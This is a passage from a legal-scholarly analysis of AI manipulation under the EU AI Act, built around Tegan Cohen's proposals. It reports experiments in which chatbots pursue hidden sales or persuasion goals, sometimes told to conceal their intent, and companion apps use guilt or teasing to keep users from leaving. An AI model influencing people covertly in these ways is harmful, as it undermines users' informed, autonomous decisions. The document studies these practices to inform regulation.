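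Finally, the app may use her data, and anything it has inferred about her weaknesses, only for the goal and in the context that she agreed to, "without the usual exceptions". Once its influence spreads beyond that context, the app becomes manipulative, even if it is still reducing her drinking. For example, if she agreed to notifications on her phone and, after an update, her grocery site starts listing wine last, she has no reason to connect the two, so the intent is hidden from her. The rule would also bar the company from telling a cocktail delivery service that she is weakest on Fridays. Cohen expects apps to go beyond the agreed context because developers constantly change their services and link them to others.

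These are principles for a law. Cohen offers no statutory wording and does not say who would enforce the restriction or what the penalties would be. Cohen also sets no harm threshold, although the article criticises the Commission's at length. Since Cohen thinks that covert exploitation wrongs people even when it benefits them, the consistent choice would be to require no harm. But then a supermarket that learned which customers cannot resist biscuits would break the same law as a casino that targeted addicts. A regulator would also need a way to discover a hidden objective, which probably means access to the system's instructions and data.

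### Whether the app's consent is any better

The article rejects consent in one section and requires it in the next. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, largely because the person is agreeing to different things. Someone who accepts a privacy notice may be consenting to uses of her data that she never imagined, by companies she has never heard of. The drinker, by contrast, seeks out the app, agrees to particular techniques and cannot waive the limits on her data.

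This works well for five text messages a day but less well for a system that learns. If the system learns that messages about her children work best, the company can ask for consent again, and do so after every such discovery, until the requests become as tiresome as cookie banners. Or it can ask at the start for consent broad enough to cover whatever the system may learn, but such a request tells her very little. The exemption also gives companies a reason to present ordinary selling as help with a customer's chosen goal. The shopper who spends recklessly after midnight, for example, might well agree to an app that promises to find bargains.

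Experimental evidence also suggests that knowing about an attempt at influence may not help people much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine put these books near the top of its results, 22.4% of participants chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. A warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered this only to 55.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

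In Cohen's terms, the warning and the label turned manipulation into persuasion because they disclosed the chatbot's purpose, but they hardly changed what people chose. Many participants did not absorb the information. With the labels in place, their average score for accurately identifying the promoted books was 35.1%, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

In a more covert version of the experiment, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. The detection rate fell to 9.5%, and 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book. This chatbot was less effective than the openly enthusiastic one, but still much more effective than the search engine.

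These participants wanted a book and had not asked anyone to change their habits, so the results are stronger evidence against disclosure in general than against the drinking app. They support Cohen's distrust of notices, but they also suggest that the consent screen is the weakest part of the proposals and that most of the protection would have to come from the limits on purpose and data.

### Systems that nobody told to manipulate

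Cohen would restrict AI "intended to modify an individual's behaviour based on individual-level vulnerabilities". Read narrowly, this phrase requires that somebody intend to exploit those vulnerabilities. A company that trains a system to increase sales without asking how it does so could then deny that intention, even if the system had learned to target compulsive shoppers. Read broadly, the phrase requires only that the company meant to change what people buy and hid this from them.

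An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much the choice matters. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. A control group read one-sided information cards. The other participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which the researchers had given a covert goal of moving them towards one option. For some of these participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the rest, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive.

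The researchers checked the policy conversations for such tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. The instructions made no significant difference to how far the policy conversations changed people's views, and both versions of the model did better than the cards. The instructions mattered more for supplements, where only the model told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did. But a political campaign could apparently give a model a covert goal, say nothing about tactics and do about as well as one that ordered it to manipulate.

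A smaller trial in Sabour (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, offers similar evidence. In it, 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent. Some agents were neutral, some had a hidden objective, and some had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Agents with only the hidden objective could sway people as effectively as those that also had the tactics.

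Both experiments measured influence whose purpose was concealed, so they come close to manipulation in Cohen's sense, although Akbulut and colleagues point out that some participants may have changed their minds because of good arguments. The experiments make the narrow reading hard to defend, because under it an operator could escape the law by giving no orders about tactics, with little or no loss of effectiveness.

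The broad reading still requires someone to have wanted to influence people. Cheong's *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* proposes a definition of manipulation that does not depend on intent. It would cover a system whose makers wanted only accurate predictions and never noticed that it was changing people's behaviour. The final Act covers effects as well as objectives. Cohen could not simply adopt Cheong's definition, because hidden intent separates manipulation from persuasion in the article. One compromise would be to treat a company as intending an effect once it knows about the effect and leaves the system running.

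### Influence without a profile

Even the broad reading would not cover a system that had no profile of the person, because Cohen restricts only influence based on a profile. Research that the article cites in its first footnote had already shown that this might be a problem. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in simple games. They then trained a second system to steer the network's choices, and finally tried that system on real people.

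In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a reward. The system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it controlled the timing. To steer players towards one square, it tended to place the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was likely to miss them. Players chose the favoured square 70% of the time, when equal rewards might suggest 50%. The system tracked each player's choices to do this, so Cohen's restriction could apply to a similar system outside the laboratory.

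A second game is a better test of the profiling limit. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. This time the system had no information about the individual player and could only change the order of the symbols. It still raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

In a third game, players invested money with the system, which repaid them generously at first and then kept more and more of it. Players were not told the system's objective in any of the three games, so the games involved covert influence of the kind Cohen describes. But the stakes were small, and Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" when CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, announced it.

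For a while, a debating experiment seemed to show that personal data made chatbots much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-4. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Without them, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

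The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The correct comparison gives a *P* value of 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment cannot establish that personalisation helped. It mostly tested open persuasion anyway, because people in a debate know the other side is trying to win, though they may not know it has their personal details.

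Much larger experiments have found that personalisation matters little in political arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recorded how 76,977 British adults changed their views after talking to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Giving the model personal information about participants added only 0.43 percentage points to its effect on their opinions. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The earlier *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4.

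The models were most persuasive when their answers included many factual claims, but those claims were then less likely to be true. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to use information. Cohen's proposals would not cover a chatbot that argued openly in this way, even if much of what it said was false. By June 2026, AI was more persuasive than experts in such arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

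None of this refutes Cohen's claim about individual weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's opinions, demographic details and political loyalties, which is very different from knowing when someone feels lonely or cannot resist a purchase. They also measured changes of opinion, not purchases or bets. The experiments show that a system can change opinions without a profile, but they don't show that a profile of someone's weaknesses would be useless.

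Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, are the clearest case from real products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, starting each conversation afresh and leaving after four exchanges, so the apps had almost nothing to build a profile from. Five of the apps answered 37.4% of the farewells with guilt, pleading or a similar tactic, while the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

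The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity explained this increase. Anger explained some of the extra messages after other replies, but enjoyment didn't explain either effect.

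These replies fit Cohen's definition only partly. A chatbot that begs the user not to leave is openly trying to keep them there. The promise of one more thing is closer to manipulation, because it looks like part of the conversation and conceals an attempt to keep the user in the app. Cohen's rule that leaving should be easy would deal with both, but it applies to technology that people adopt to change their own behaviour, which a companion app usually isn't. The restriction itself wouldn't apply either, since the same line works on almost anyone who says goodbye.

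A regulator could try to close this gap by treating whatever a chatbot learns during a conversation as profiling. That would be reasonable for a system that detects that someone is upset and changes its sales pitch, but a stretch for a stock reply to "goodbye". Cohen's reason for the limit suggests a better solution, which is to restrict covert influence in private exchanges, with or without a profile. Cohen excludes general nudges because the public can see and discuss them, but a conversation with a chatbot is private even when its tactics are the same for everyone. Such a law would cover a chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books, but not price tags or posters. It would also apply to far more products than Cohen had in mind, so the missing harm threshold would matter even more.

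## The final Act, its amendments and the article's reception, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, a few months after the article appeared, the European Parliament voted to rewrite both bans. After negotiations with the member states, most of its changes became part of the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. *Regulating AI*, by Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, reproduces the draft and Parliament's text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

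| | 2021 draft | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques (first ban) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distortion of behaviour | Intended | Intended, or simply an effect | Intended, or simply an effect |
| Weaknesses (second ban) | Those of a group, due to age or disability | Those of a person or group, including known or predicted personality traits | Those of a person or group, due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
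| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Required likelihood of harm | Likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |

### What changed and what stayed

The new wording addresses Cohen's main objection to the first ban, because a technique no longer has to be imperceptible to be prohibited. It also covers systems that nobody instructed to manipulate people, since an effect on behaviour is now enough.

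The final Act's harm requirement is broader than the draft's in one respect and narrower in another. Financial loss now counts, so the ban can protect people who lose only money. But the harm must be significant, which the draft did not require.

Causation is still a hurdle, and the first ban now specifies more of the causal steps. The technique must distort a person's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

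Parliament wanted the Act to cover vulnerability much more broadly than the final text does. Its list of weaknesses was left open by the word "including" and named "known or predicted personality traits", which are what profiling produces. This wording came closest to Cohen's individual-level vulnerability, but the negotiators dropped it. The final Act protects individuals as well as groups, but only from the exploitation of weaknesses that arise from one of three listed causes.

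The third of these, the Council presidency's addition, does nothing for someone whose weakness is tiredness or impulsiveness.

Parliament also wanted to exempt subliminal techniques used in approved therapy if the patient gave specific informed consent. This exemption was similar to Cohen's for persuasive technology, but narrower. Article 5 of the final Act does not include it, although Recital 29 protects lawful medical treatment.

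### How the Commission interprets the bans

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the Commission issued its Guidelines. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

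The Act still does not define "subliminal". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* defines it very close to the broad way Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed. Under this definition, a technique can be subliminal even if people can see the stimulus. The definition includes misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The airline's booking page could therefore count as subliminal even though the free option is visible, but a seat fee would hardly be significant harm.

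The Commission's examples also resemble Cohen's. Both cover subvisual and subaudible cueing, embedded images and misdirection, under the same names and in that order. They also both describe misdirection as taking advantage of "vulnerabilities in attention". The footnotes to the Commission's list do not cite Cohen, and most of the vocabulary comes from older writing on advertising and web design, so both may have used a common source. Still, the resemblance is the strongest hint of the article's influence in any official text.

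Zhong and colleagues warned in their paper, written before the final negotiations, that the word "purposefully" might let developers escape the ban by saying they had never meant to manipulate anyone. They proposed banning systems that "invoke" manipulative techniques instead. Lawmakers kept "purposefully", but the European Commission interprets it as describing the technique, which must be designed to undermine people's autonomy or "objectively aim" to do so. No human has to intend this. A system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rewarded them during training.

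The provider doesn't need to intend the harm either, which settles a point Cohen found unclear in the draft. A provider can avoid liability for incidental manipulation if it took appropriate precautions.

This interpretation is sensible as policy but somewhat stretches the meaning of "purposefully". The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. A company could cite that advice in court to argue that the word requires a purpose.

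Recital 29 extends the first ban in a way that Cohen did not propose. It covers people who know about a technique but cannot control or resist its effect, as the Future of Privacy Forum also notes. Cohen does not count an influence as manipulation if its intent is apparent, however hard it is to resist. The recital could cover a chatbot that openly tempts a recovering alcoholic, the kind of case Klenk used against definitions like Cohen's.

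The ban itself may not reach so far. It applies only if the system impairs the person's ability to make an *informed* decision, and the Commission explains this mainly in terms of what the person knows, such as the options, their risks and how the system may affect their behaviour. The alcoholic may know all of this and still drink. The Commission avoids the problem by speaking of "informed and autonomous decisions", but "autonomous" does not appear in the ban.

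Lawful persuasion falls outside both bans. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, a system is likely to count as lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with the relevant laws. Cohen distrusts most of these safeguards. The Commission admits, in a footnote about chatbots and deepfakes, that some techniques may distort behaviour despite a notice, and that the ban might then still apply.

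Personalised advertising is legal by default. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The Commission considers a message unlawful when it exploits an individual's vulnerabilities to the point of significant harm. One of its examples is a chatbot whose advertisements exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into ruinous financial decisions.

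The average-person standard has also survived, though in a weaker form. When a system affects a group, authorities should normally ask whether the technique would impair the decisions of an average member of that group. The Commission borrows this approach from consumer law. In a 2024 case about the Italian bank Compass Banca, the Court of Justice confirmed that even an average consumer may have cognitive biases. If manipulation is too personalised for the average to be useful, authorities may consider the system's effect on a particular individual. Authorities don't have to use this exception, but if they do, it largely meets Cohen's objection to standard persons.

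The European Commission reads the second ban much more narrowly. It takes a "specific" social or economic situation to mean a status or membership of a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority, rather than a situation unique to an individual. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Cohen had drawn the opposite conclusion from the fact that anyone can be vulnerable. The Commission adds that the first ban may cover the exploitation of loneliness and other weaknesses that the second ban does not list, so most of Cohen's cases now depend on the first.

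### The tired gambler

Suppose a betting company's system infers from a healthy thirty-year-old's slow typing and late hours that she is exhausted. She bets more when tired, so the system sends her bonus offers then. She sees the offers and knows the company wants her to bet, but she does not know why the offers arrive when they do.

The 2021 draft would almost certainly have allowed this, for the same reasons it would have allowed the midnight shopping app. Even if she had developed a gambling disorder, a psychological harm, neither ban would have covered the technique.

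The second ban in the final Act does not protect her either, because tiredness, like loneliness, is not a social or economic situation. The ban might apply if the system had picked her out because she was deep in debt.

She has a better chance under the first ban. The Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors", and fatigue is a good example of the last. Its examples of personalised manipulation include messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities. Because the company times its offers to her in particular, an authority could judge their effect on her rather than on an average gambler.

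The company's best defence is that its system did not make the gambler tired. The first ban requires a system to impair a person's ability to decide, and hers was already impaired when the system detected it. The second ban has no such requirement because, as the Commission explains, the people it protects already have a reduced capacity to make informed decisions. An exhausted gambler does too, but exhausted people are not among the groups the ban lists. The law therefore makes it harder to protect her from a system that detects a weakness than from one that creates it, although Cohen wanted to restrict both.

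An authority could answer that the company impaired her decision by choosing when to make the offer. The company's own records might prove this. If she accepts 5% of offers sent at random times and 30% of those sent when the system classifies her as exhausted, she probably would not otherwise have placed most of the bets that follow the timed offers. The Commission requires only enough evidence that the effect is likely, not proof that it has already happened.

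The harm must also be significant. Losing €20 once is not, but losing €20 several nights a week for a year might be, because the Commission counts cumulative effects. A gambling disorder very probably would be. The number of people affected also matters, but the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case", so a company that takes €20 once from each of a million tired people would probably escape the ban. So would a campaign that nudges a million voters, even though the ban now mentions harm to groups.

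Finally, the company would have a weak case if it blamed her losses on whatever was keeping her awake. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a company can neither control nor reasonably foresee, but this system was built to detect her fatigue.

She therefore has a case under the final Act that she did not have under the draft, but only if her losses are serious and a court accepts the Commission's broad reading of manipulation.

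### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both manipulation bans unchanged. In Article 5, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) only adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Regulation entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, but the new bans have applied only since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new bans use the word "manipulates" to mean altering an image, which is unrelated to Cohen's subject.

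The structure of the new bans is more relevant. Neither requires proof of significant harm or of a changed decision. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent. The same approach could work for manipulation, with companies responsible for manipulative behaviour they could have found by testing. But an intimate image is much easier to recognise than an impaired decision, so legislators would still need a good definition of what companies have to test for.

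National market surveillance authorities enforce the manipulation bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to them, but people rarely complain about influence they haven't noticed, so authorities will need to investigate on their own initiative.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, six months after the bans took effect. A year later, the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Enforcement has therefore started slowly, and the Commission's examples are illustrative and do not set precedents.

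For less damaging manipulation, the planned Digital Fairness Act may matter more than the AI Act. The Commission has been preparing this consumer law to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to help the airline's customers soon.

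### How scholars have used the article

In a 2024 paper presented at AAAI, a major AI conference, Zhong and colleagues cite the article three times, always briefly. They list Cohen among the critics who thought the draft Act would not achieve its aims. They also credit Cohen with the point that AI has the advantages of precise targeting, scale and relentless collection of feedback.

The third citation is a mild complaint that Cohen, like Franklin and colleagues, tried to clarify the draft's terms but "rarely provided illustrative examples". This is unfair to the article if it means examples in general. Cohen describes Vicary's cinema, the KFC commercial, the airline page and Dr Becker's Blackbox, a device that an American shopping mall used against theft. It played "I am honest. I will not steal" repeatedly, too quietly for shoppers to hear.

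The complaint is fairer if it is about examples of AI using these techniques. The Blackbox and Vicary's slogans did not involve AI, and the machine learning version of the airline page is hypothetical. The disputed Facebook pitch is the closest to such an example.

Zhong and colleagues try to fill the gap by describing three subliminal techniques and five mental shortcuts that AI might exploit. For instance, a shop's system could learn that a customer buys expensive things and show her a high price first, so that later prices seem reasonable. Many of their examples are also hypothetical, and they concede there is no concrete evidence that AI has used subliminal techniques to manipulate anyone. Other examples stretch the idea of manipulation. In one, software keeps popular snacks in stock, so people see them more often and perhaps overestimate their popularity. Cohen would not restrict this,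 because it works the same way on every shopper.

They take their definition of manipulation from an article by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, not from Tegan Cohen, so their citation of "Cohen 2018" is not evidence of her influence. On this view, manipulation interferes with how people reason, while deception gives them false information to reason with. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so the definition covers nagging and open pressure, which Tegan Cohen's leaves out.

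They also suggest banning systems that are designed for a vulnerable group but fail to meet its needs, such as a social skills chatbot whose jokes autistic users might take literally and act on. This would extend the second ban to cover carelessness as well as exploitation, though the ban would still protect groups. The lawmakers did not adopt the suggestion.

Zhong and colleagues say that Parliament amended the bans "partly in response to these criticisms", meaning those of Cohen, Uuk, and Franklin and colleagues. They offer no evidence for this, and Cohen probably deserves little of the credit. Uuk and the Council presidency had proposed two of the main changes by 2022, and Cohen's article came out only a few months before Parliament voted. The article may have strengthened a case that others had already made.

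Later scholars have made similar arguments, though this does not show that they took them from Cohen. Leiser (2024) describes how deceptive design has developed from overt tricks into subtler "psychological patterns" driven by AI, and finds that the Digital Services Act's rule against deceptive design has limited reach. This finding supports Cohen's doubts about relying on related laws to fill the gaps. Cheong locates the problem in weaknesses of the AI supply chain that make manipulation possible and hard to trace to any one company.
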